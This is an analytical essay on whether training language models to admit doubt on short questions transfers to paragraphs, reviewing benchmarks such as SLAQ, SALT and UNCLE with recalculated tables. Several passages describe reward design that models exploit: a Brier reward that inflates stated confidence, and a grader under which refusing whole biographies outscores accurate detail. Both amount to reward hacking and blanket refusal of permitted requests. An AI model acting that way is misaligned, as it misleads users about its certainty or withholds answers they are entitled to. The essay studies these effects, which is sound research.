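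Rewarding stated confidence does not automatically solve this. Liu and Wang added a Brier term to CURE's reward, so that each claim earned z + 1 − (z − q)² − 0.6, where z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and q is the stated confidence. If the model states its true chance p of being right, the average reward per claim is 0.4 + p². This is always positive, so even a claim the model expects to be false adds to the reward if the model labels it 0%. During training, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. Liu and Wang attribute this partly to a growing majority of correct claims, which made high confidence a safe default.

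Learning from a paragraph is also harder than the thresholds suggest, because standard GRPO applies one score to every word of a reply. If a biography with 12 correct claims out of 20 scores above its group's average, training makes all 20 claims more likely, including the eight wrong ones.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

Training on short questions could teach a model either of two rules. Under a whole-reply rule, the model judges whether it can answer the request, then answers or refuses. Under a claim rule, it checks its confidence in each claim before stating it, and withholds or hedges the doubtful ones.

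A short answer contains one claim, so the chance that the whole answer is right, the average confidence across its claims and the confidence in that claim are the same number. Both rules lead to the same answers and earn the same reward on every training question, so the reward cannot favour either. Which one the model learns depends on its earlier training and on how the learning algorithm generalises.

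The rules give different results in a biography. Suppose the model could make ten claims about the botanist, five with a 90% chance of being right and five with a 30% chance, and its training used a threshold of 0.5.

| What the model learned | The biography | Claims stated without doubt | Expected errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-reply rule, based on the chance that everything is right (0.1%) | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
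| Whole-reply rule, based on average confidence (60%) | All ten claims, no hedges | 10 | 4 |
| Claim rule | Five firm claims, the rest hedged or omitted | 5 | 0.5 |

A model may also write a biography with no hedges because it has learned to refuse only when given a certain kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues' model stopped refusing even unanswerable questions when the prompt didn't tell it to say "I don't know".

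The design of abstention training gives some reason to expect the whole-reply rule. The training rewards a refusal that replaces the answer, but never a sentence that admits one gap and continues. In the collapse experiments, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, before it had stated any claim. If a model made that choice at the start of a biography, the choice could only cover the whole text.

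Two-part questions could distinguish the whole-reply rule from the claim rule during training. If a user asks when and where the botanist was born and the model knows only the place, a model following the whole-reply rule would either refuse or guess the year, while one following the claim rule would answer "Graz" and admit that it doesn't know the year. The grader would have to score the parts separately, because a grader that accepts only complete answers would mark the second reply wrong.

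## The same fact asked alone and inside a longer answer

A model that follows the claim rule states a claim only when it is confident enough. The botanist example assumed that the model is equally confident whether a user asks for the birth year alone or the model reaches it halfway through a biography. If facts are harder to recall in a paragraph, the model will make too many errors there, even if the habit it learned on short questions transfers perfectly. Researchers have tested whether recall is harder in a paragraph, using models that had no special training in admitting doubt.

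### Five facts, together and one at a time

ul Islam and colleagues built a benchmark called SLAQ to compare the two formats. They chose 600 topics from 15 categories of English Wikipedia, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini read each article and wrote five short questions with one answer each, plus a long request listing all five. For the Punic Wars, one short question asks when the first war took place, and the long request asks for a discussion that covers this and four other points. The researchers checked everything by hand and found errors in 77 of the 3,600 items.

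They tested 16 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every short question separately in one sentence, and answered the long request in a single reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each fact right or wrong in each format. Let Sₖ be 1 if the short answer on fact k is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Lₖ be the same for the long answer. The measures, averaged over the facts of a topic, are:

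- short accuracy F_S = average of Sₖ, and long accuracy F_L = average of Lₖ
- alignment = share of facts for which Sₖ = Lₖ
- signed alignment = average of a score that is +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ

Alignment compares only the correctness of the two answers, not their content. If a model dates the First Punic War to 264–243 BCE in one format and to 264–241 AD in the other, the fact counts as aligned because both answers are wrong.

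Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in each format, and all but the two smallest did better on short questions. Nearly every model had an alignment of 73–78%. Signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both.

Signed alignment always equals F_S + F_L − 1, so it adds no information beyond the two accuracies. It is negative whenever they average below 50%, however consistent the model is. Combined with alignment, though, it shows how much of the agreement comes from facts the model gets right in both formats and how much from facts it gets wrong in both. If alignment is 75%, a signed alignment of −0.01 means that 37% of facts are right in both formats and 38% are wrong in both, while −0.51 means 12% and 63%. Some agreement also arises by chance. A model with 25% accuracy in both formats would have an alignment of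 about 63% even if its success in one were unrelated to its success in the other.

The next table shows an invented model with 45% accuracy on short questions, 40% in long answers and 75% alignment, all within the reported range.

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked alone | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong when asked alone | 10% | 45% |

The design's main strength is that it separates two kinds of error in the long answer. The model fails on 45% of the facts in both formats, which suggests that it doesn't know them. For another 15%, it answers correctly when asked the fact alone but not in the longer reply, which suggests that it has learned the fact but fails to retrieve it. In this study, ul Islam and colleagues found that most mismatches were of this kind. They also analyzed the model's internals and found that the two formats relied on less similar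 components when the answers did not match.

Some mismatches probably have causes other than answer length. Gemini's verdicts agreed with a human annotator's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its mistakes in the two formats were independent, it would label about 12% of facts differently even for a perfectly consistent model, and a measured mismatch of 25% would mean a true mismatch of about 17%. The study also has no control in which a model answers two wordings of the same short question. A model that has learned a fact only weakly might get it right under one wording and wrong under another, even when both answers are short.

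The benchmark does not measure abstention either. The judge gives no credit for a fact the long answer doesn't address, and a short reply of "I don't know" would not match the reference answer, so admitting a gap scores the same as inventing a date. The prompt also told models to answer everything in the request. ul Islam and colleagues suggest the steady level of alignment is an intrinsic property of modern language models. But their largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

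### Do answers get worse as they go on?

In the long answers, accuracy fell by about five percentage points with each position in the request, from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requirements at once makes retrieval progressively harder.

The questions may also get harder from first to fifth. The 51.3% accuracy on the first fact is higher than most models' accuracy on the short questions as a whole, and a list of five requests seems unlikely to make its first item easier than a question asked alone. More likely, o3-mini tended to put questions about the most prominent facts first. The paper reports neither short-answer accuracy for each position nor a test with the five requests in random order, either of which would show whether the later questions are harder.

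The researchers also found that right and wrong answers came in runs. A model was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. They call this momentum, meaning that successes and errors reinforce themselves. But runs would also appear if models knew more about some topics than others, and the benchmark mixes well-known topics with obscure ones. If a model had a 60% chance of getting each fact right on half the topics and a 20% chance on the other half, and no answer influenced the next, it would be right about 60% of the time after four right answers in a row on a topic and about 24% of the time after three wrong ones.

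| Answers just before, in the same reply | Next answer right, as reported | Next answer right, with no influence between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One or more wrong | 30% | 33% |
| One or more right | 45% | 50% |
| Four right in a row | 57% | 60% |
| Three wrong in a row | 24% | 26% |

The invented model comes close to all four figures. The reported runs are therefore compatible with momentum but are not good evidence for it.

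To find out whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to change the earlier text. Amit and colleagues did this with the DNA task in their SALT benchmark, which asks a model to replace each letter of a sequence with its complement. They corrected some of the wrong letters a model had already written, or replaced some of the right ones with wrong ones, and had the model write the next letter again. On average, corrections raised the chance that the next letter was right by about 12 percentage points, and introducing errors lowered it by about 23. The share of right letters in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

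Length was also associated with errors. After adjusting for earlier mistakes, the chance of a right letter fell by 43 points over the course of an answer, with 95% of that fall in the first 67 letters. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so they treat this as an association. Neither result carries over directly to biographies. A model that continues a sequence that already contains a mistake may lose its place in the input, which has no clear counterpart in recalling where a botanist studied.

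Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*) tested factual text more directly, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and checked each claim against Wikipedia, then, if necessary, against Google results. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For 140 subjects other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Assuming that the longer biographies repeated the claims in the shorter ones and that the number of claims grew in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the added claims were unsupported, compared with 5.5% of those in the 100-word biographies.

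They then tested three explanations for the decline in biographies.

One possibility was that errors lead to further errors. Within a biography, a claim was only slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, with a correlation of about 0.1, and there was no link between claims further apart. This calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, which removes differences between well-known and obscure people. The researchers also introduced errors into the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue from it. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. This was a mild test, since 83% of the claims in the altered sentences were still supported, and a wrong birthday has little effect on the rest of a biography.

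Another possible explanation was that a long preceding text makes recall harder. GPT-4o wrote a fixed-length section about a person's career after a section on their early life. As the early-life section grew from about 100 to 400 words, precision in the career section only fell from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation was that the model states its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split evenly between two parts. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on the pair of topics, even though both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. The researchers conclude that this "facts exhaustion" is the main cause of the decline.

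The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The DNA task doesn't require recalling facts, so the model can't run out of facts it knows. In an open biography, a model can leave out facts it is unsure of, but in SLAQ it can't, because the user chooses the facts. The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is therefore the most relevant to open biographies, though it comes from one model and from texts of 500 words at most. It is also fairly encouraging for transfer from short answers to long text. If claims later in a text are wrong mainly because the model knows less about them, it would probably be unsure of them as short answers too, so training it to admit doubt in short answers could also help it do so in long text.

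### Confidence late in a text

A model that has learned to admit doubt will flag its errors only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Amit and colleagues tracked both through the long answers in SALT, measuring confidence as the average probability a model gave to the fragments of each unit. The expected calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to above 0.5 near the end, where confidence and accuracy differed by more than 50 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell as the answers went on, so the error probably rose because the probabilities stayed high.

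The researchers also tried converting each raw score into the share of right answers among units with similar scores in separate data. This reversed the pattern: calibration error was high at the start and much lower through most of the answer. The conversion pools units from all positions, so it is probably too pessimistic for the accurate opening and closer to the truth later on. A single conversion from score to accuracy therefore does not fit a whole answer. A threshold tuned on short answers could instead be too lenient late in a paragraph.

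Recalibrating the numbers also doesn't solve the harder problem of finding which claim is wrong. In SALT, confidence separated right from wrong lines better than right from wrong units, such as single entries in a row of a matrix. A model might therefore signal doubt about a passage without being able to identify the wrong claim in it. The confidence that models stated when asked was a poorer guide to correctness than the probabilities of the text. Models trained to reason at length before answering got more units right than otherwise similar models, but were worse at ranking right units above wrong ones.

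Because SALT's tasks involve computing and copying, these patterns may not hold when a model recalls facts for a biography.

### Learning a fact and learning to answer a question about it

For 10% of the facts, the invented model in the table above was right only in the long answer. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but a model can also learn a fact and be unable to produce it when asked a particular kind of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, and the capitals of fictional countries.

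In the first stage of training, one copy saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same capitals as statements and in four other forms, including a question and an instruction to name the capital. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements. The researchers then tested 300 of the new capitals using several forms of request, including a list-entry form, "- Capital of X:", that neither copy had seen in training.

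Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time, so both had learned the facts. On the list entry, the copy trained only on statements got none right, and the other got 97.7% right. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the first copy. The researchers then varied what the model saw in the first stage:

| First-stage training | New capitals right, from the list entry |
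|---|---|
| Statements only | 0% |
| Capitals in five forms | 97.7% |
| Capitals in a short label form, all with wrong answers | 63.9% |
| Currencies, as statements and short labels | 90.0% |

Even wrong answers helped, so the model had learned something about the form of the request, independent of the facts. The words just before the answer mattered most. In a related experiment with several kinds of fact, ending the list entry with "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Adding an unrelated passage of about 30 word fragments before the request did not change which forms worked.

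Jang and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call the context state, the numbers the model computes at the last position before the answer. When they replaced this state for the list entry with the one from the statement form, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The state for a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%. The fact was therefore already in the model, and the replacement changed only whether the model could retrieve it.

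The experiment tested single answers rather than paragraphs, in models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. The effect depends on what a model learned earlier. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, answered 60.3% of the list entries correctly after statement-only training. Commercial assistants have seen questions in many forms, so they probably show smaller gaps than Pythia did.

Even so, the result weakens an assumption behind abstention training, that a model which fails a short question hasn't learned the answer. A biography might introduce the botanist's birth year with "She was born in", which resembles the sentences from which a model would have learned the date, while a question in a chat may resemble them less. Abstention training that labels the date as unknown would then teach the model not to give a date it has learned. If the habit carried over to the biography, the model would hedge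 a date it would otherwise have gotten right.

### Which habit should carry over

Suppose the invented model learned to answer short questions perfectly, stating the 45% of facts it gets right and declining the rest. If it copied these decisions into its long answers without otherwise changing them, it would state 45% of the facts firmly. It would get 15 of every 45 wrong, so a third of its firm claims would be false, although it never made a mistake on a short question. Judging errors may inflate the share of false claims, but any true mismatch between the formats produces some. The model would also withhold another 10% of the facts, which it would have got right in the long answers.

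If a model copied its short answers into a longer reply, its accuracy on each fact would stay the same, but learning to decline or hedge doesn't make a model do that. The rule for deciding when to state a claim should carry over, applied to the model's chance of being right at that point in the text. Suppose the break-even confidence is 0.5, and the model gets a birth year right 60% of the time when asked alone but only 40% of the time as the fifth item in a longer reply. It should state the year in the short answer and hedge it in the longer reply. If the percentages were reversed, it should decline the short question and state the year in the longer reply.

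A benchmark like *UNCLE*, which uses short questions to determine which facts a model can state correctly, would count that justified hedge as a fault. To score the hedge fairly, researchers would also have to measure how often the model gets the fact right inside a paragraph, for example by having it write the same paragraph several times before abstention training.

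## Models trained on short answers, tested on paragraphs

To test transfer directly, researchers have to train a model to admit doubt on short questions only and then ask it for paragraphs. Yang and colleagues did this in *UNCLE* (May 2025), and for comparison also trained the same models on long answers and on a mixture of short and long answers. They used two small models, and parts of the paper contradict each other, so the numbers need some checking.

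### Paired questions about the same facts

Yang and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a property and a value. They chose 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, kept the most common properties for each type, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. GPT-4o then wrote the questions. For the film *V for Vendetta*, there is one long request for a paragraph covering the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards, and six short questions cover the same facts one at a time. The benchmark has 3,932 long requests and more than 20,000 short questions.

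Naming the facts in the request makes it possible to compare models on the same facts. If a user only asks for an introduction to a film, one model may hedge the running time while another never mentions it. Naming the facts also prevents a model from filling the paragraph with facts it is sure of.

GPT-4o also judges the replies, marking each requested fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It is instructed to mark a fact incorrect if the paragraph leaves it out, so leaving out a date scores the same as inventing one. A partial answer counts as correct if it doesn't contradict the reference. Human annotators who checked 100 samples found that the judge had erred on 5% of the long answers and 3% of the short ones.

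The reference answers are also incomplete. The only distribution format listed for *V for Vendetta* is video on demand, so the judge might reject "DVD". A model that answered correctly could then appear not to know the fact. *UNCLE* leniently counts a fact as known if one short answer in five is right, but that would not correct the error if the model gave the same answer every time.

### Five measures and a worked example

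Each fact is either known or unknown to the model, and the reply states it correctly, states it incorrectly or expresses doubt. The five measures are:

- factual accuracy (FA) = correct facts / (correct + incorrect facts)
- uncertain accuracy (UA) = unknown facts with doubt / all facts with doubt
- known-to-correct rate (KCR) = known facts stated correctly / all known facts
- unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR) = unknown facts with doubt / all unknown facts
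- expression accuracy (EA) = (known facts stated correctly + unknown facts with doubt) / all facts

Yang and colleagues report the measures as percentages without the counts behind them, but the counts follow from the measures. EA is the average of KCR and UUR, weighted by the share of facts the model knows. When Llama-3-8B wrote paragraphs after training on short answers, its KCR was 73.7%, its UUR 13.4% and its EA 50.5%. The share of known facts is therefore (50.5 − 13.4) / (73.7 − 13.4), or about 61.5%. Its UA of 48.4% then gives the total number of doubtful facts, and its FA of 56.7% gives the number of correct ones. For every 1,000 facts, the result is roughly this:

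| | Correct | Incorrect or left out | Doubt expressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 453 | 107 | 55 | 615 |
| Unknown | 53 | 280 | 52 | 385 |
| Total | 506 | 387 | 107 | 1,000 |

Calculating the five measures from the table gives values within 0.2 points of those reported. FA is 506 / (506 + 387), UA is 52 / 107, KCR is 453 / 615, UUR is 52 / 385 and EA is (453 + 52) / 1,000.

UA gives credit even for randomly placed doubt. In this matrix, a model that expressed doubt at random would get a UA of 38.5%, because that is the share of facts it doesn't know. The reported 48.4% is only ten points higher. EA gives equal credit for stating a known fact and doubting an unknown one. It gives no credit for a needless hedge or a false statement, so it doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

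### Ten models before training

Yang and colleagues first tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models, and prompted each one to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. In long answers, GPT-4 expressed doubt on 6.0% of the facts it didn't know, and no other model did so on more than 4.0%. The models stated 79–96% of their known facts correctly.

The models admitted doubt hardly more often in short answers, where the highest rate on unknown facts was 5.4%. GPT-4 admitted doubt more often in paragraphs (6.0%) than on single questions (3.1%). Before any special training, then, these models rarely admitted doubt in either format, so they had little such habit to transfer from short answers to paragraphs.

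Yang and colleagues concluded that open models express doubt more accurately than closed ones. In long answers, the open models' UA was 37–58%, against 8–32% for the models they class as closed. Much of this difference probably comes from how much each model knows. By the same arithmetic as above, about 15% of the facts were unknown to GPT-4, which had a UA of 13.8%, and about half were unknown to Qwen2-7B, which had a UA of 57.8%. Neither model was much better than chance at choosing which facts to doubt. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

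### Short data, long data and a mixture

Yang and colleagues then trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in three ways. All three used supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 examples, followed by direct preference optimization on 20,000. None of the training data came from *UNCLE*.

The short-only data followed the method of Cheng and colleagues, including its strict rule that the model knows an answer only if it gets it right ten times out of ten. For the long-only data, the researchers split long answers into atomic claims and checked each one. The preferred text kept the right claims and replaced the wrong ones with expressions of doubt, while the rejected text hedged the right claims and stated the wrong ones firmly. This teaches the claim rule directly, because both texts mix firm and doubtful statements and differ only in where the doubt falls. The mixed data was 30% short and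 70% long.

The table gives the share of unknown facts on which each model expressed doubt (UUR) and the share of known facts it stated correctly (KCR).

| Model and training data | Long answers: UUR | Long answers: KCR | Short answers: UUR | Short answers: KCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 1.1% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| Short only | 13.4% | 73.7% | 38.6% | 79.5% |
| Long only | 40.7% | 57.6% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
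| Mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 79.4% |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.2% | 78.9% | 3.5% | 89.7% |
| Short only | 10.8% | 79.5% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| Long only | 37.8% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 62.7% |
| Mixture | 43.1% | 61.2% | 28.1% | 81.9% |

Training only on short answers raised Llama's doubt on unknown facts by 36 points in short answers but by only 12 in paragraphs, so about a third of the gain carried over. For Mistral, about a fifth carried over. The training questions were trivia, but a change of subject cannot explain the difference, because the short and long test questions cover the same films, people and diseases. The short-trained model had little trouble expressing doubt about these when asked about them one at a time.

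The doubt that did carry over was also only slightly more common on unknown facts than on known ones. In paragraphs, the short-trained Llama expressed doubt on 13.4% of unknown facts and, by the counts above, on about 9% of known ones. In short answers, it did so on 38.6% and about 14%. The gap, which is what makes doubt informative, shrank from 24 points in short answers to 4 or 5 in paragraphs.

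Long-only training increased doubt in paragraphs far more, but the models also stated many fewer of the facts they knew. Its effects carried over to short questions. Llama, trained only on long answers, expressed doubt on 71.3% of unknown facts in short questions, and its EA there rose from 55.8% to 65.0%, slightly above the 63.7% from short-only training. For Mistral, long-only training raised EA on short questions from 53.8% to 60.8%, less than the 64.1% from short-only training. Yang and colleagues suggest that long answers, which involve doubt about several facts at once, prepare a model for the easier short format. Another reason is that, of the two rules, checking each claim also works for a reply with a single claim, while accepting or refusing whole questions doesn't tell a model how to handle a paragraph when it knows only half the facts.

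### What the doubt costs

The counts for Llama's paragraphs show the effect of each kind of training more clearly. These are again estimates per 1,000 facts, based on the reported measures.

| Training | Stated correctly | Incorrect or left out | Doubt on known facts | Doubt on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 574 | 416 | 6 | 4 |
| Short only | 506 | 387 | 55 | 52 |
| Long only | 380 | 357 | 106 | 157 |
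| Mixture | 448 | 318 | 103 | 132 |

After short-only training, the paragraphs contained 29 fewer errors than the untrained model's, but also 68 fewer correct statements. Long-only training removed 59 errors and 194 correct statements. Break-even confidence is a way to judge whether losing those correct statements is worthwhile, given how much harm an error does. If a correct statement gains one point, an error loses one and doubt scores zero, all three kinds of training lower the score on long answers, from 158 to 130 for the mixture, 119 for short-only and 23 for long-only. They raise it on short questions, from 260 to about 294. If an error loses four points, all three trained models beat the untrained one on paragraphs too, and the mixture is clearly the best.

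The comparison counts omissions as errors. After long-only training, the number of known facts that the paragraph got wrong or left out rose from 107 to about 155 per 1,000, but the model may have omitted some of these rather than misstated them. If a reader prefers a missing date to a false one, the scores above penalize that model too heavily.

The counts also cannot show which rule the short-trained Llama followed. Of every 1,000 facts, it expressed doubt about roughly 55 that it knew and 52 that it did not. A model that hedged individual claims badly would produce such numbers. So would a model that refused about one request in nine outright and stated everything firmly in the rest, if it knew about half the facts on the subjects it refused. These failures are very different for a user. Researchers could tell them apart by counting the paragraphs that contain both firm and doubtful statements,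 which the five measures do not capture.

On long answers, prompting Llama without further training did about as well as short-only training. When Yang and colleagues put ten hand-written examples of hedged answers in the prompt, the model expressed doubt on 12.5% of unknown facts and stated 75.8% of known facts correctly. Its doubt was also better placed than after short-only training, with a UA of 64.0% against 48.4%. The same approach failed on short questions, where the model expressed doubt on 86.2% of unknown facts but stated only 23.4% of known ones correctly.

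The mixture gave both models their highest EA on long answers, 53.6% for Llama and 53.7% for Mistral. Llama's gain was small, as its EA before this training was 50.7%. Yang and colleagues tried shares of long data from 10% to 90% and picked 70% after seeing the results on *UNCLE*, so the figures for the mixture may be slightly too high.

### A figure that doesn't match the table

Yang and colleagues also checked how often a model expressed doubt about the same fact in both formats. They report that Llama, after short-only training, expressed doubt about 40.1% of facts in both formats and about another 3.4% only in long answers. Taken at face value, this would be strong evidence of transfer, since the model would be expressing doubt about 43.5% of the facts in its paragraphs.

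The main table rules this out. It implies that the model expressed doubt on about 10.7% of the facts in long answers. Even if the model had also hedged every known fact that it failed to state correctly, the total could not exceed 21.3%. The reported 54.6% for the mixture is also impossible, since the table implies about 23.5%. Even for the untrained Llama, the figure shows firm statements in both formats for 91.8% of facts, while the table implies at least 96%.

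The table is the safer source, because its rows largely agree with each other. All four Llama rows above, across both formats, imply that the model knows about 61.5% of the facts. Mistral's short-only row for long answers is an exception. Its KCR of 79.5% and UUR of 10.8% should give an EA of about 50.9%, but the table lists 47.0%. If the UUR is wrong, it should be about 1.6%, and if the KCR is wrong, it should be about 73%. In the comparison by fact, Mistral expresses doubt on only 0.6% of facts in long answers after short-only training, which fits the lower UUR better. Mistral may therefore have shown almost no transfer.

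The caption and the running text also define "U-C" in opposite ways. In the caption, it means doubt in the short answer and certainty in the long one, which is the botanist's case. The remark that U-C often exceeds its counterpart could therefore support either conclusion. The table settles the direction for the Llama model trained on short answers, which expressed doubt on about 23.7% of facts in short answers and 10.7% in long ones. So for at least 13% of all facts, it admitted doubt when asked directly but not in the paragraph.

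Yang and colleagues published the work under a slightly different title at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. That version's abstract still reports a gap in alignment between the two formats and greater gains from training than from prompting.

### Refused biographies after mixed training

Wang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in December 2025. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, with reinforcement learning and report that the caution the models learned from short questions generalised to long answers. Their main evidence is that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biographies requested in *FActScore*, and MiMo about 20%, where they might otherwise have made unsupported claims.

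The short-answer results are strong. After training, Qwen3-4B answered 28.9% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA wrongly, down from 65.9%, and 45.4% correctly, up from 33.7%. On a set of mathematical problems that have no answer, it recognised 74.2% as unanswerable, up from 5.5%. These figures come from a version of the training in which the model also summarised its reasoning and the grader checked the summary.

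But besides short-answer questions, the training data included questions about long documents, as well as open-ended requests that a language model had rewritten from trivia questions, such as a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. The model had to answer these open-ended requests from memory, while the grader checked its claims against documents. Wang and colleagues did not report a version trained only on short answers, so the refusals could have come from the other training data.

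The rewards make that the more likely source. Refusing a short question earned 0.1. For long answers, the grader was told to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in need of no source, with disclaimers listed as an example of the last kind. A reply passes if every sentence is supported or needs no source. If the grader followed these instructions, a reply consisting only of "I have no reliable information about her" would earn the full point for accuracy and lose at most 0.2 for lack of detail. The total would be at least eight times the reward for refusing a short question. Refusing would also earn more on average than writing a detailed biography with less than an 80% chance of being entirely right, and for an obscure subject the chance is nearly always lower than that.

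In their tests, Wang and colleagues also count a long answer as accurate only if all its claims are right, and they count an answer with no claims as accurate. The table gives their results on 100 *FActScore* biographies.

| Model | Replies counted as accurate | Claims supported | Claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 |
| Trained, reasoning not checked | 44.0% | 52.2% | 5.2 |
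| Trained, summary of reasoning checked | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 |
| MiMo-7B, before training | 1.0% | 19.1% | 19.7 |
| Trained, reasoning not checked | 21.2% | 32.7% | 9.6 |
| Trained, summary of reasoning checked | 10.0% | 27.2% | 11.3 |

If Qwen3-4B refused 30 of the 100 biographies and made no claims in those replies, about 14 of the other 70 were entirely right, or 20%. That is still better than 5%, but well below 44%. For MiMo, a refusal rate of 20% would account for nearly all of the 21.2%. The version with the summary scored 10.0%, so it could not also have refused 20% of the time unless the judge rejected claims in some of the refusals.

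Before training, Qwen3-4B made about 4.8 supported and 11.8 unsupported claims per reply. The version with the summary made about 6.1 supported and 1.9 unsupported claims, although it refused many requests altogether. This improvement is too large to come from refusals alone, but it isn't evidence of transfer from short answers, because the training also rewarded accurate long text. The other trained versions made fewer supported claims as well as fewer unsupported ones.

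Wang and colleagues counted the refusals by hand and did not test whether the models refused mainly when they lacked information about the person. Without that test, the refusals could be well targeted or could reflect a general tendency to refuse biographies. The count also leaves out hedges inside the paragraphs the models did write. The 30% is not comparable with Llama's 13.4% on *UNCLE*, which is a share of unknown facts.

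Whether the prompt tells a model to admit doubt also matters. Wang and colleagues' model stopped refusing unanswerable questions once the prompt no longer told it to say "I don't know", an instruction that was in only half of its training prompts. If a model's caution on short questions depends on such an instruction, readers need to know whether a test on paragraphs included one. The prompts in *UNCLE* always tell models to express doubt, and the rates of doubt were still low.

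The trained models also wrote less. On LongFact, a set of open questions on many topics, Qwen3-4B's replies shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7, while the share of supported claims rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. To counter the shrinkage, Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training. Its replies grew longer late in training, but this method was the least accurate of the three they compared. They also tried rewarding replies that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's, but this didn't raise the number of claims. Much of the apparent caution in long answers could therefore come from leaving claims out.

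### False claims in the reasoning

Newer models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so even a short question can produce a long text full of claims. Most training rewards only the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied what happens to the false claims in this reasoning in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. In their example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after placing the mountain in Arizona. The reward for the right answer then makes every part of the reply more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

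The researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions each from two datasets, rewarding only the final answer. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false claims from the reasoning of correctly answered questions and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the model's false claim among several wrong options. They measured how often the model picked that claim before and after the training step that had rewarded it. On average, the rate rose by 4.83 percentage points. For false claims about questions the models had not trained on, it rose by only 0.17 points, so general changes in the model's confidence cannot explain the increase.

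In the TriviaQA experiments, the models memorised claims they later took back in their reasoning about as strongly as those they let stand, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. Memorisation was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because few replies to such questions are right, so GRPO gives each right one a larger boost. A second round of training did not erase the memorised claims, and a penalty for drifting away from the original model reduced memorisation only slightly.

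They also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After the training step that had rewarded the false claim, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average. Atmakuru and Goyal treat this as a measure of abstention, but it is a weaker test than an open question. A model that picks "None of the above" is asserting that the other options are wrong, not admitting that it doesn't know.

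This matters for transfer because a biography contains the kind of side facts that the reward ignores. A model could learn to answer a question about a mountain's name correctly while becoming more likely to give the wrong location for the mountain when it writes a paragraph. The experiment does not show that this happens, because it used multiple-choice questions and did not ask the models for paragraphs, although the false claims also became more probable as free text. Its reward gave no credit for abstaining, but abstention training would probably not remove the problem. If a model invents a birth year in its reasoning and then declines to answer, and most other replies in its group are wrong, the refusal earns an above-average reward and the invented year becomes more likely too.

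Wang and colleagues tried checking the reasoning itself as a remedy. When the grader checked every claim in the reasoning, scores improved on questions about a supplied document but fell on LongFact, possibly because the grader treated tentative steps as final claims. Checking only a summary of the reasoning gave more balanced results and took less computation. But a summary can leave out claims the model has retracted, and Atmakuru and Goyal found that training reinforces retracted claims as strongly as other claims.

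## Training models to attach confidence to each claim

In the *UNCLE* experiments, models expressed doubt in paragraphs most often when their training data included paragraphs. Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to train models to mark doubt inside a longer text. Some need a checker to verify every claim in the training texts. Others train on questions with one checkable answer, which also tests whether such questions can teach a model to judge its claims one by one.

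### Paragraphs graded by what a reader learns

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if a doctor reads a model's case reports and is 60% sure of each diagnosis, about 60% of those diagnoses should be correct.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" used a commercial model to turn short trivia questions from TriviaQA into requests for a paragraph. In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs for each request. The commercial model merged these into one paragraph and attached a confidence to each claim that reflected how often it appeared in the samples. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence".

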